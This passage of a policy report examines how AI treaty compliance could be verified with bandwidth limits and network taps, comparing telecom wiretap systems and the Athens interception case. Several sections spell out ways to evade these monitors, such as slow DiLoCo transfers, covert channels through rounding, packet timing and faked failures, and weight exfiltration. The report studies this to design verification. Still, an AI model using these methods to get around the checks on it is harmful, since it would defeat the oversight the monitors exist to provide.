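A treaty could also ignore the content and limit how much data groups of chips may exchange. Scher and Thiergart, for example, propose connections with too little bandwidth for gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype under Scher's supervision, which they describe in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). They did the project with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

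Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers, each with two GPUs, and installed software that recorded how many bytes passed between them. When they trained language models across both servers, the traffic averaged 2–3 gigabytes a second. When the servers answered questions in text, it averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm, peaking at around 700 kilobytes a second. They set the limit at 1 megabyte a second, which separated all of their training runs from all of their ordinary use except loading a model onto the GPUs. Loading briefly exceeded the limit and would need special treatment.

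They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which the two servers work separately for many steps between exchanges of results. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150–200 megabytes a second.

A more patient cheat could send the same 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second, which would take about 28 hours. The prototype also had an alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, and staying below that would take about 50 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary training run took around an hour and a half, so the limit would slow training for a model this small but not prevent it.

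Training is easier to stop for large models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that one exchange of gradients for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, comes to about 1.3 terabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, that would take more than 15 days to send.

However, a real data center would probably need a higher limit. The image test came close to 1 megabyte a second with only one request every two seconds. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the vendor Lucid Computing, recommends 1 Gb/s for a rack of 72 GPUs, to leave room for customers who send many images. At that speed, each gradient exchange for DeepSeek-R1 would take about three hours. If a training step took ten seconds and the racks exchanged gradients every 500 steps, they would compute for about 1.4 hours between exchanges. The limit would make the run take about three times as long, which a determined state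 might accept.

Lucid Computing concentrates on much larger models, such as one with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for today's frontier. Holding one copy of that model and its training data structures would take the memory of at least 36 racks, so the racks would have to communicate constantly during training. The design also sends each request to a random rack, which makes it harder for one rack to pass intermediate results to another. The company estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long. An AI system generated the analysis behind that figure, and the company has not yet built the design or tried to attack it. The company concedes that the guarantee is weaker for models below the current frontier.

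Both approaches depend on assumptions about how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the work is largely generating answers, and only a small part resembles ordinary training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether reinforcement learning would fit under the limit. They warn that the operator could easily falsify their prototype's readings, because the monitor was software on the operator's own servers. They report that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a limiter into separate network processors. Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, have also built prototypes of network taps.

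Bandwidth limits have two advantages for a first agreement. The Verifier learns only how much data passed, which reveals little about the Prover's models, and the count works equally well on encrypted traffic. But the Verifier can't use a byte count to tell an approved model from an unapproved one when both are answering questions. A limit could therefore support a ban on large training runs, but not a rule that a model must pass certain tests before release.

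## Who controls the capture point

An operator can falsify the readings of a bandwidth monitor that runs on its own servers, but a Verifier that controls the monitor could use it to copy the Prover's models. Telecom systems face a similar choice about who controls the capture point, the place in the network where equipment copies traffic. They have settled it in three ways. The operator's staff can start each interception, the state can start it without them, or the operator can host a splitter that feeds an intelligence agency's equipment.

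### Activation by the operator

Under Section 105 of CALEA, starting an interception inside a carrier's switching premises requires both a court order or other lawful authorization and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The employee must follow FCC rules, which require the carrier to keep a signed record of every interception and to report any illegal surveillance it discovers on its premises.

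A police officer without an order would therefore have to persuade or deceive an employee of a different organization, who has to sign for the interception. The employee can check that the order exists, but not whether the officer told the judge the truth.

The safeguard also fails if someone reaches the interception functions without going through an employee, as intruders did in a Greek mobile network in 2004. (In 2025 the FCC adopted, and later withdrew, a reading of section 105 that would have obliged carriers to keep such intruders out.)

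### Direct access by the state

Russia's interception system, SORM, gives the operator no control over interception. In *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights described the 1999 rules for mobile networks. The operator installs the interception equipment and connects it to a remote-control terminal belonging to the security service (FSB) or the police. The operator gives the terminal a password, which the terminal then changes, locking the operator out. When officers enter a target, the equipment must start copying within thirty seconds. The rules forbid the equipment to log whom it has intercepted or what it has sent to the terminal.

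Russian law requires a court order for each interception, but officers don't have to show it to the operator. A man identified only as Mr N. challenged this in 2000, and Russia's Supreme Court struck down the rule that let officers withhold orders. The communications ministry repealed the rule a month later, but in 2006 it said the repeal did not oblige anyone to inform operators or give them a copy of the order. In 2008, Moscow's city council discussed a proposal to make officers show their orders. The FSB and the interior ministry replied that the orders were classified, and the proposal failed.

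Zakharov, a publisher, could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone. The European Court of Human Rights still let him challenge the interception system and found that it violated his right to privacy. The judges considered the system "particularly prone to abuse" because officers could intercept anyone's calls without having to show an order. They added that, without logs, no supervisor could discover an interception that lacked an order. Prosecutors may inspect the agencies, but they can examine counterintelligence interceptions only after someone complains, and the targets never learn that they have grounds to complain.

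The documented abuses involve authorizations, which leave a paper trail. Notes by Russian district courts show that judges approved requests without seeing any supporting material, and that some orders covered every telephone in the area of a crime. Interception without an order would have left no such record, so a lack of proven cases is weak evidence that officers obeyed the law.

Other countries besides Russia have direct access. In 2014 the British mobile company Vodafone published a report, covering 29 countries, on the government demands it had received between April 2013 and March 2014. *Vodafone's Transparency Report*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), quotes a passage saying that the law in a few of those countries required direct access "bypassing any form of operational control" by the company. The German broadcaster DW reported that Vodafone receives no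 interception demands in those few countries because the agencies are already connected. The number of demands there therefore doesn't show how many wiretaps the agencies run.

Access Now, a digital rights group, thought the report hinted that Albania, Qatar, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Hungary could have such access. British law at the time let officials carry out a warrant without the provider's help. Vodafone thought governments should publish the figures themselves, since a company can count only the demands it receives.

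India's Central Monitoring System, which the government began to roll out in 2013, divides control between two parts of the state. Previously, an agency took its order to each telecom operator, whose staff set up the interception. Under the new system, the agency takes its order to a field office of the telecommunications department, which sets up the interception centrally. The government says that the agencies cannot enter targets themselves and that the office that enters them cannot see the content.

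If that is accurate, a dishonest official in one office would need an accomplice in the other, but both offices belong to the same government. When India built the system, senior home ministry officials, not judges, issued the orders, and a committee of senior officials reviewed them. The government has published so little about the system that outsiders can hardly tell whether anyone has misused it.

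A 2019 law also requires Russian internet providers to install filters that can interfere with traffic. The filters are known as TSPU, the Russian initials for "technical measures to combat threats". Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, supplies them, tells providers where to put them and controls them once they are installed. Previously, providers received a list of banned websites and chose how to block them, with uneven results.

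Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, studied these filters without access to any of them. They tested connections from three home networks in different Russian cities and looked for blocking that worked identically at all three providers, which suggests central control. To recognize the filters from abroad, they relied on how a filter queues the fragments of a split packet before forwarding them, because the queue's limit is distinctive enough to identify the filter. Of four million internet addresses in Russia, more than a million, spread over 650 networks, were behind at least one filter.

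The system grew from an idea to this scale in less than three years. A treaty device could perhaps spread as quickly, but only if the Prover's state ordered its companies to install it, as Russia did with this system.

In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the filters to slow down Twitter across the country, although Twitter's domains were not on its published list of banned sites. Users could notice the slowdown, and Xue and colleagues could find the filters, because the filters sit in the path of the traffic and change how it flows. Their measurements would not reveal a splitter that only copies the light, or an officer who listens to a call through SORM.

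### A splitter in the operator's building

The best-known hosted splitter was in an AT&T building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, ran the seventh-floor room where the company's fiber backbone met the rest of the internet. According to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026), the fibers also ran down one floor to a cabinet of splitters, which sent a full copy of the traffic into Room 641A. Only employees with NSA clearance could enter that room.

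Klein took his evidence to EFF in January 2006, after retiring. It became part of a lawsuit against AT&T, in which he filed the *Declaration of Mark Klein in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2006). In a statement that CorpWatch republished as *US: AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, he pointed out that the circuits did not need the cabinet and that it weakened their signal. He argued that its only purpose was to let a third party examine the data.

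Klein could see which cables entered the room but not what the machines inside selected or kept. EFF's summary of the testimony, which also draws on a former FCC adviser, describes equipment well suited to capturing and analyzing large volumes of data for surveillance. The testimony is strong evidence of copying, but only indirect evidence of how the NSA used the copy. The court never decided whether the arrangement was lawful. In 2008 Congress gave immunity to companies that had helped with such surveillance, and a judge dismissed the case the following year.

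AT&T cooperated, but the German company DE-CIX objected. It runs a very large internet exchange in Frankfurt, where hundreds of networks pass traffic to one another. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, obtains copies of some of this traffic under government orders. DE-CIX sued, arguing among other things that the exchange also carries messages between people in Germany. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the suit in 2018, holding that the government could oblige DE-CIX to cooperate and that the company could not invoke its customers' right to private communications.

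In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a separate complaint by journalists and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders against the BND's foreign surveillance. It held that the German constitution also protects the communications of foreigners abroad and that the law governing this surveillance was unconstitutional. Parliament had to rewrite the law and create independent oversight. An oversight council can now examine what the BND does with its copies, but DE-CIX, as the host, still can't.

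### Control between rivals

| System | Who can switch it on | Who has the logs | Who could notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | A carrier employee, given a lawful order | The carrier | The carrier; the police, if a tap delivers nothing |
| SORM | The security service or the police | Nobody, because the rules forbid logging | Hardly anyone |
| Central Monitoring System | A government telecom office, at an agency's request | Not public | A committee of senior officials |
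| TSPU | Roskomnadzor | Not public | Users and researchers, when it affects traffic |
| Room 641A | The NSA, once AT&T had installed the splitters | Not public | Cleared staff; others saw only the cables |
| DE-CIX | The BND, under a government order | The BND | An independent council, under the law passed after the 2020 ruling |

In all six systems, the operator and the agency answer to the same state, which can settle their disagreements, as it did in DE-CIX's case. Two rival states have no higher authority to settle theirs, so each would have to be able to tolerate whatever the other did with its share of control.

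If the Prover activates the tap, as a carrier does under section 105, it can leave the tap off or switch it on late. A permanently active tap would avoid the daily decision to turn it on, but the Prover would still control the power supply and the cables. Direct access solves this by giving the Verifier sole control, but this is worse for the Prover because the Verifier could steal its most valuable secret, the model weights. A frontier model's weights might fill a terabyte, which a 400 Gb/s link can carry in 20 seconds, so even brief misuse could be enough to take them.

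With a hosted splitter, the Prover, like Klein, would know exactly which traffic enters the Verifier's locked room but not what leaves it. India's division of roles is closer to what a treaty needs because neither office can do the whole job alone, but under a treaty it would have to work between parties that expect each other to cheat.

The two states could instead hand the tap to a neutral agency, but they would then have to trust the chips inside it, which is difficult. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a hidden backdoor that researchers built by changing only a chip's dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The circuit layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope could hardly have revealed the change. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would trust in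 nuclear inspections, and according to Cankaya they have failed.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. Each side brings its own chips, and the other side can observe their inputs and outputs through optical splitters, which are fused strands of glass or patterns etched into a glass chip. The splitters contain no transistors or software that could hide a function, so both sides can inspect them fairly easily. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the observer from sending anything back.

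A packet leaving the data center first reaches the Active Warden, which overwrites header fields and fixes the timing of packets. A processor that the Verifier trusts then computes the hashes. The Prover controls a second timing stage, which each hash passes through on its way to the Verifier, so that the hash processor can't signal to the Verifier by varying its delays. Splitters give the Prover a copy of the outgoing hashes and let the Verifier's side check that the Prover's timing stage hasn't altered them.

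The hash processor reads the Prover's traffic, much as the machines in Room 641A read AT&T's. But the Prover can recompute each hash, so it would notice if a rigged processor sent 32 bytes of stolen data in place of a hash.

The Prover should check the hashes promptly. In Cankaya and colleagues' example of 100,000 GPUs, the data center sends 200 million packets a second. With one hash for every 150 packets, the hash fiber carries about 43 megabytes a second. At that rate, a rigged processor that replaced every hash with stolen data would need about six and a half hours to send a terabyte. A Prover that checked within a minute would lose at most 2.6 gigabytes before it noticed.

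The Active Warden needs a source of random numbers because it can't fill every header field with zeros. Zeros are fine for padding, but the sequence numbers that open an internet connection have to be unpredictable, or an attacker could hijack the connection. A customer could also hide data in port numbers. Choosing between port 5000 and port 5001 can send one bit with each connection, which at 1,000 connections a second is around 10 megabytes a day.

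If either the Prover's chip or the Verifier's chip supplied the random numbers alone, it could choose numbers that encode a message. The device therefore uses the coin-flip protocol. Suppose the Prover's chip commits to 0110 and the Verifier's to 1010, each by publishing a hash of its number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them into 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. To steer the result, a chip would need the other chip's number before committing to its own. A chip could withhold its number when the result was unfavorable to its side, but the other side would notice.

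The chips prepare these values in bulk, and the Active Warden uses them strictly in order. Both sides therefore know which value belongs in the next field and can check through their splitters that the warden used it, without having to trust the warden. However, both coin-flip chips hold the values before they appear in the traffic, so neither should have an unmonitored connection to the outside.

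Because the traffic passes through the device, the Prover can't switch it off without cutting its own connection to customers. The Verifier could also cut that connection by having its coin-flip chip stop supplying numbers. The parties would need to agree on who may repair or bypass the device.

The two governments would also need a procedure for disagreements. If the Prover computes a different hash from the one on the fiber, it knows that something is wrong, but a third country would see only two governments blaming each other's chips. The victim could detect cheating and then protest or leave the treaty, but it might not be able to convince anyone else.

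### Physical monitoring and remaining channels

Cankaya and colleagues assume that all traffic into and out of the data center passes through the device, and that someone physically monitors the site to ensure this. A hidden fiber or radio transmitter would defeat the design. Less obvious channels, such as signals sent through the power lines or as changes in heat, might also defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues compare the problem to an insider threat because the Prover controls the building.

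This assumption moves part of the control problem from chips to buildings. Cables and walls are easier to inspect than processors, but inspectors would need access to the Prover's site, and any cameras or sensors they left there would contain chips of their own. The two sides would again have to decide who may switch these devices on and who sees the recordings.

Even with perfect monitoring of the site, the device only limits what gets out. Messages going in are harder to clean, because customers' requests can contain almost anything and rewriting them could spoil the service. The Prover could hide instructions for an undeclared job in ordinary requests and run the job inside the data center, though the device is meant to stop the results from leaving.

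Some results could still leak through the answers, because the checking facility's tolerance for rounding differences leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the Prover controls every answer, but the channel is by far the largest one remaining.

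Exactly reproducible output would close this channel. DeepSeek published software for it in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

Packet timing leaves the Prover a smaller covert channel. If the device released packets every 10 milliseconds at 100 Gb/s, each release could contain up to 625,000 small packets, and the Prover could encode about 19 bits per release in the number of packets it sent. It could hide much more in the order of packets from different connections. The device could prevent this by sending a fixed number of packets for each connection in a fixed order. The Prover could then encode little except through the opening and closing of connections.

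The Prover could also send information by faking hardware failures. If an answer could run to 8,000 tokens, choosing the token after which it breaks off conveys about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience training a large model that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine failures a day. A Prover that stayed within that number could send roughly one kilobit a day, which is too little to transmit a model but enough for a short message, such as whether a secret test succeeded.

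These figures are calculations for a device that exists only in simulation, and Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs to be tested on real equipment and attacked by specialists in cyber and physical security. A first version could use one server to answer requests, one gateway device and a second server to check the results. Testing it could show whether the chips can monitor each other at the speed of the link, but not whether inspectors could find every other route by which data could leave a large data center.

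## Cost, delay and the cooperation of operators and manufacturers

A Verifier can't use even a well-tested tap until operators install it, and some taps would also require manufacturers to change their chips. CALEA also depended on operators and manufacturers. It gave carriers until October 1998 to prepare their networks for interception, and in 2004 about 400 carriers were still asking for more time.

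The law also required regular audits. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined the program six times between 1998 and 2008. Its reports from 2004, 2006 and 2008, each titled *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, contain most of what outsiders know about the cost and delay.

### Who paid for old and new equipment

The U.S. Congress authorized $500 million for carriers' costs and treated equipment differently depending on when it was installed. Under section 109, the government could pay all reasonable costs of modifying equipment installed by January 1, 1995. If a carrier asked for the money and the Attorney General did not agree to pay, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it.

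The carrier normally paid to make newer equipment comply. It could avoid this cost only if the FCC found that compliance was not "reasonably achievable", after considering factors such as telephone rates and the carrier's finances. The government could then pay the extra cost or excuse the carrier from complying. By 2006 the FCC had never excused a carrier in this way.

Section 104 applied a similar rule to capacity. The Attorney General had to publish how many simultaneous interceptions agencies might need in each area, and carriers had at least three years to add the capacity. But a carrier that reported a shortfall counted as compliant until the Attorney General agreed to pay for the expansion. In 2004 the FBI still had no estimate of the cost of this capacity.

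Section 106 required manufacturers to supply carriers with the necessary features "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". The act doesn't define either phrase.

It was fair not to make carriers pay to meet a duty that didn't exist when they bought their switches. But a carrier with old switches lost nothing by waiting, because it remained legally compliant while it argued with the FBI about the price, even though its equipment could not carry out a CALEA wiretap.

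### Licenses before activation

Little happened in the first few years. GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the FBI had not settled its requirements. By March 1998 the dispute over the punch list had begun, carriers had not modified any equipment, and the FBI had not paid them anything. That September the FCC moved the deadline to June 2000 because no available technology met even the industry's own standard. Industry groups sued over which equipment counted as "installed or deployed" by the 1995 cutoff, and lost in August 2000.

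The FBI bought nationwide licenses for the interception software from five manufacturers, so that any carrier with the right switches could use it for free. The manufacturers initially asked for $734 million for all the licenses, and the FBI negotiated this down to about $447 million. The first agreement, with Nortel, cost about $102 million, and the largest, with Lucent, cost $170 million. The auditors repeatedly declined to say whether the prices were reasonable, because the manufacturers would not provide adequate cost data.

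The licenses did not oblige any carrier to turn the software on. The FBI's lawyers pointed this out in September 2000 and warned that activation would need more money from Congress. Carriers had to set up new procedures and security policies, and a few needed extra hardware. The FBI thought the carriers' bids were exorbitant. Proposals from three carriers totaled more than the entire $500 million, and another carrier later asked for $170 million when the fund had about $45 million left.

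In 2005 the FBI finally reached agreements with Verizon, for $2.9 million, and BellSouth, for $1.6 million. The 2006 audit puts the price at roughly $2,500 per switch. According to the 2008 audit, talks with Qwest and SBC failed, but the FBI said both companies activated the software without payment from the fund. In 2007 Congress took back most of the money left in the fund. By then, $451.7 million from the fund had gone to licenses and only $7.5 million to deployment, activation and testing.

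By buying centrally, the FBI got a volume discount and avoided negotiating software prices with more than a thousand carriers. But it spent nearly all its money before it knew when carriers would activate the software or what that would cost. The Verizon contract was better designed, because it paid a fixed price for each switch that Verizon certified as working, but the FBI did not test the switches. A treaty could also pay per working tap, but the Verifier would have to run the test itself, for example by sending known packets through the link and checking that the right hashes came out.

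### How many switches were ready

In 2006, after more than $450 million had been spent, the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on only 10 to 20 percent of wireline (fixed-line) switches. For wireless switches, it estimated about 50 percent of those installed by 1995 and 90 percent of the newer ones. The auditors would not vouch for these figures.

There is good reason to doubt this, because the estimates are identical to those in the 2004 audit, which in one passage describes them as shares of only the switches that already had the software. That reading fits the newer wireless switches better, since only 85 percent of them had the licensed software. If it is also right for wireline switches, 42 percent of which had the software, only about 4 to 8 percent of all wireline switches were ready in 2004.

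However, carriers gave the auditors much higher figures for the 2006 report. Five wireline carriers said that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, along with 39 percent of their 4,135 older ones. Those 2,909 compliant switches alone would be a fifth of all the wireline switches in the FBI's 2004 data, so the FBI's estimate was probably out of date by 2006, unless the carriers exaggerated.

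| Switches | Had the licensed software, 2004 | FBI estimate of activation | Compliant according to carriers, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireline, installed by 1995 | 39% | 10–20% (all wireline) | 39% of 4,135 |
| Wireline, newer | 51% | 10–20% (all wireline) | 100% of 1,285 |
| Wireless, installed by 1995 | 85% | About 50% | No such switches in the sample |
| Wireless, newer | 85% | About 90% | 100% of 872 |

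Nobody could settle the matter, because CALEA did not require carriers to report which switches complied. The FCC did not even have a complete list of carriers, since the states license them. Some carriers told the FCC that they had never conducted a wiretap because nobody had asked them to. The FCC could not tell whether these carriers were ready to conduct one or were counting on never receiving an order.

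In November 2005 the FBI mailed carriers a voluntary survey. The 258 that replied had 3,858 switches, about a fifth of the national total, and nearly 40 percent of these could not produce a compliant interception. Of the 1,530 switches that failed, 169 lacked the interception software and 151 had it installed but not activated. On the other 1,210 the software was active, but the carrier had not trained its staff to use it or had not made it available to police for some other reason. Most of the switches that failed would therefore have counted as compliant under the FBI's usual measure.

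Even when staff could operate the software, it did not always work properly. Between 2005 and 2007 the FBI tested 12 providers of newer services such as internet telephony. The auditors reviewed 50 of the faults the FBI found, and 26 of those faults left police with incomplete data. In one case the system missed some of the target's communications.

Unlike CALEA's software, which may sit unused for years, a treaty tap would run all the time, so the Verifier would notice at once if it stopped sending hashes. A tap that sent hashes for only part of the traffic would be harder to notice, so the Verifier would need regular tests like those the FBI ran on newer services. It would also need a full inventory of links from the start to know how many taps to expect.

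### Why newer switches complied sooner

The auditors considered litigation over technical standards the primary reason for the delay. The litigation explains why everything was late, but because the standards applied to both old and new switches, it does not explain why the same companies had finished only the new ones.

Payment explains the difference better. Wireline carriers told the auditors that they were waiting for the FBI's money before starting or finishing work on their old switches. One carrier had activated none of its 1,900 old switches, but another had activated all 634 of its own, so the work was evidently possible on at least some old equipment. Carriers had to pay for the work on newer switches themselves, so waiting could only postpone the bill. The FBI also supported extensions for carriers that fitted the work into their normal software upgrades, which made it less disruptive.

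Demand for wiretaps probably also explains part of the gap between wireline and wireless. In 2004, 88 percent of authorized wiretaps were for portable devices, so wireless carriers had more reason to expect an order.

Fear of penalties can't have influenced carriers much, because the FBI had not brought any enforcement actions by 2006. The FBI reasoned that carriers that had not been reimbursed were compliant for their old equipment and that extensions covered their new equipment. An industry representative concluded from the lack of enforcement that police had never lost important evidence because of a carrier's failure. Local police explained that they didn't go to court because a hearing could take three months and they needed the wiretap immediately.

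Agencies usually made do with a traditional wiretap, which cost about $250, because one with CALEA's features cost about $2,200. Carriers set these fees, and one charged $600 for a wiretap in Nevada but up to $2,600 for the same service in California. Of the 82 agencies that reported using electronic surveillance, 31 said that fees limited how many wiretaps they ran. A treaty should probably not let the Prover charge for each challenge. At $2,200 each, the 3,200 random challenges in Cankaya and colleagues' example would cost about $7 million.

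By the time the FBI was ready to pay for old wireline switches, the auditors doubted it was still worthwhile, because police were now more concerned about mobile phones and the internet. AI hardware goes out of date much faster than telephone switches did, so a treaty exemption for existing equipment would matter for fewer years. But a state could train several frontier models in those years, and it could keep old clusters running longer than usual because they were exempt.

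### Cost estimates for treaty taps

Cankaya gives the most detailed cost estimates for treaty taps, but Cankaya is a proponent of the taps and made the estimates before anyone had deployed one. The table applies the estimates to a data center that costs $9.3 billion, Cankaya's figure for xAI's Colossus 1.

| Links | Share of data center cost | For a $9.3 billion data center |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Under 0.01% | Under about $1 million |
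| Storage fabric | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million |
| Optical part of the compute fabric | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million |

Cankaya estimates that tapping the outside links would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers (the modules that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. The estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic as users' questions and answers would produce. Even if the total is several times too low, cost would not be a serious objection to these taps.

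For the compute fabric, the lowest estimate is about $25,000 for each unit of 256 GPUs. Most of this pays for the optical switch and the FPGA that take the random samples. The highest estimates are for taps further inside the fabric, where operators may have to replace multimode transceivers. Cankaya expects tap-compatible transceivers to add about 0.1 percent to the cost of a data center if the operator orders them from the start, but about 1 percent if it has to replace existing ones.

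The storage estimate is less clear. An appendix puts it at 0.6 to 0.75 percent for a fabric that already has suitable fiber, which is higher than the range in the main text. But the listed parts come to only $35,000–60,000 per $12 million unit, or 0.3 to 0.5 percent. The total reaches the appendix's range only with about $40,000 more for replacement transceivers, so the higher figure probably describes a retrofit.

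CALEA's early cost estimates are a reason to be cautious about estimates for treaty taps. Before Congress passed the act, the FBI's director expected compliance to cost between $500 million and $1 billion, while the industry expected $3–5 billion. Neither side had done much engineering analysis, and each had a stake in the figure. Estimates under a treaty are likely to have the same problems, and operators hoping for compensation or an exemption would have reason to quote high prices.

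Cankaya's itemized costs are also mainly for parts, and downtime could easily cost more. By Cankaya's figures, a 256-GPU unit that answers users' questions might earn $100,000 a day. If fitting $25,000 worth of taps took a unit offline for one day, the lost revenue would be four times what the taps cost. For a data center with 200,000 GPUs, a day offline would cost about $78 million. Operators could avoid much of this loss by working on one link at a time or waiting for planned maintenance, as the FBI let carriers do, but that would slow installation.

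### Dependence on chip makers

Operators could install most optical taps with parts already on the market, although Cankaya warns that optical switches may be in short supply. Tapping the copper links inside a rack requires either a modified switch chip, which only its manufacturer could supply, or a retimer, a chip that cleans up the signal and sends it on. Standard retimers have no output for a copy of the data, so their manufacturers would have to add one. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

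By December 2004, manufacturers had met their obligation under CALEA to provide solutions, but carriers were still putting these into operation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The manufacturers were mostly supplying software, which carriers could load onto switches they already owned. Operators can't add a copying circuit to a chip that is already in a rack, so a treaty that relied on modified switch chips would cover only new racks unless operators replaced the chips in the old ones.

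Section 106 also worked within one country's legal system. Under a treaty, a data center in one state may use chips designed by a company in the other. That company could delay the modified chips or overcharge for them, and its government could then accuse the data center's state of missing the deadline. The treaty would need to require each state to make its manufacturers supply both sides, as section 106 did within one country, but with a specified price and delivery date instead of "reasonable" ones.

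### Starting on a fixed date

CALEA set a fixed compliance date, but extensions repeatedly delayed it. After the first extension to June 2000, carriers obtained or requested further extensions to 2002, 2004 and 2006. The act limited each extension to two years but not the number of extensions. From 2001, a carrier that filed a proper application automatically received a preliminary extension before the FCC ruled on it. Some delay was unavoidable because, by one carrier's account, developing interception software generally took 18 to 24 months and could not start until the requirements were clear.

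The FBI paid far more per switch when it had an event to prepare for. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it agreed to pay Qwest $6.2 million to make the network around Salt Lake City ready for court-ordered surveillance at the 2002 Winter Olympics. The 2004 audit dates the agreement to February 28, after the Games had ended, so it is unclear whether the network was ready in time. The agreement covered 29 switches at more than $200,000 each, although the price also included arrangements for delivering the intercepted material to police. Three years later the FBI paid Verizon and BellSouth around a hundredth of that per switch. Installing taps under a treaty might also be much more expensive if the treaty allowed only a few months for it, and probably no amount of money would shorten the wait for modified chips to a few months.

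If a treaty required every link to have a tap on the day it took effect, states would have to shut down large parts of their data centers or ignore violations from the first day. They could instead set different deadlines for different links. The treaty could take effect only once the outside links had taps, since those taps are cheap and use available parts. Storage and optical compute links could get taps later, during planned maintenance, and new data centers could have tap-compatible transceivers from the start. For copper links, the deadline could depend on when the modified chips became available, with a final date so that a manufacturer could not postpone it forever.

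Until then, some links would have no taps, and an operator with something to hide would have good reason to report supply problems. Under CALEA, a carrier in that position could apply for an extension. A treaty could discourage delay by restricting every untapped cluster in some other way, such as limiting the bandwidth between its racks or stationing permanent inspectors on site. The same restriction should apply during any dispute about who pays, so that a Prover could not count as compliant just because nobody had paid for its taps.

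## Break-ins through interception systems

CALEA's auditors worried that the police could not use interception software that carriers had installed but not activated. In Greece, intruders used such inactive software to tap the prime minister's phone. Two decades later, Chinese state-backed intruders entered American carriers and, according to the FBI, copied information from wiretap systems. Treaty taps would attract similar attackers, since the traffic passing through them could include a frontier model.

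### The Athens case

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, upgraded the software on its Ericsson switches. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs what happened next from parliamentary testimony, technical documents and interviews.

Ericsson's interception system consisted of a call-copying function inside the switch and an optional management system in which the operator's staff entered each court order. The upgrade included the copying function, as Ericsson's accompanying letter stated, but Vodafone had not bought the management system. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Vodafone would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords needed to activate interception.

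In a complete installation, the management system lists the taps that staff have requested, and the switch lists the taps that are running. An audit can compare the two lists, and a tap that appears only on the switch's list is probably illegal. Vodafone had no list of requests to compare. Greece's decree on interception procedures did not take effect until March 2005, two years after the copying function arrived.

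Between August 4 and 10, 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three switches and used the copying function directly. Whenever a target made or received a call, the switch sent a copy to one of 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered. The network encrypted calls only over the radio link, so the switches handled them unencrypted. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, senior military officers, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy.

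The taps ran for almost seven months. On January 24, 2005, an update to the intruders' software interfered with text messages, and a switch automatically reported the failures. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and on March 4 Ericsson told Vodafone about the unauthorized software, which had about 6,500 lines of code. Ericsson's investigators recovered the tapped numbers from memory copies that the switches made regularly.

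Vodafone lost much of the other evidence. Its chief executive had technicians remove the software on March 8, two days before he told the government, and the removal almost certainly warned the intruders. The switches kept transaction logs for only five days to leave space for billing data. In July an upgrade erased the access records on two servers, and nobody had kept backups. Vodafone also destroyed the visitors' book for one site under its normal six-month retention rule. Its head of network planning died the day after the removal. The circumstances remain disputed, but Prevelakis and Spinellis found no established connection with the taps. Nobody has found recordings of the calls. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an alleged NSA operative.

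The Greek communications privacy regulator, ADAE, fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. According to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*, the regulator counted 106 targets and found that the company had not adequately protected its network. *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal* (2006) reports that Vodafone called the fine "illegal, unfair and baseless" and complained that the inquiry had left out Ericsson.

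The missing management system helped the intruders because they could start taps without creating the records it would have kept, but this may not be the whole explanation. The intruders also hid the tapped numbers from the switch's own list, and they appear to have altered the commands that technicians use to check a switch. Even with a complete list of court orders, an audit that relied on the switch's output might have found nothing wrong. Prevelakis and Spinellis therefore suggest monitoring from a separate computer that runs its own software. Telephone companies already analyzed call records for marketing, and Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that Vodafone's records might have revealed the taps, because calls to the intruders' phones coincided with the targets' calls.

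### Salt Typhoon

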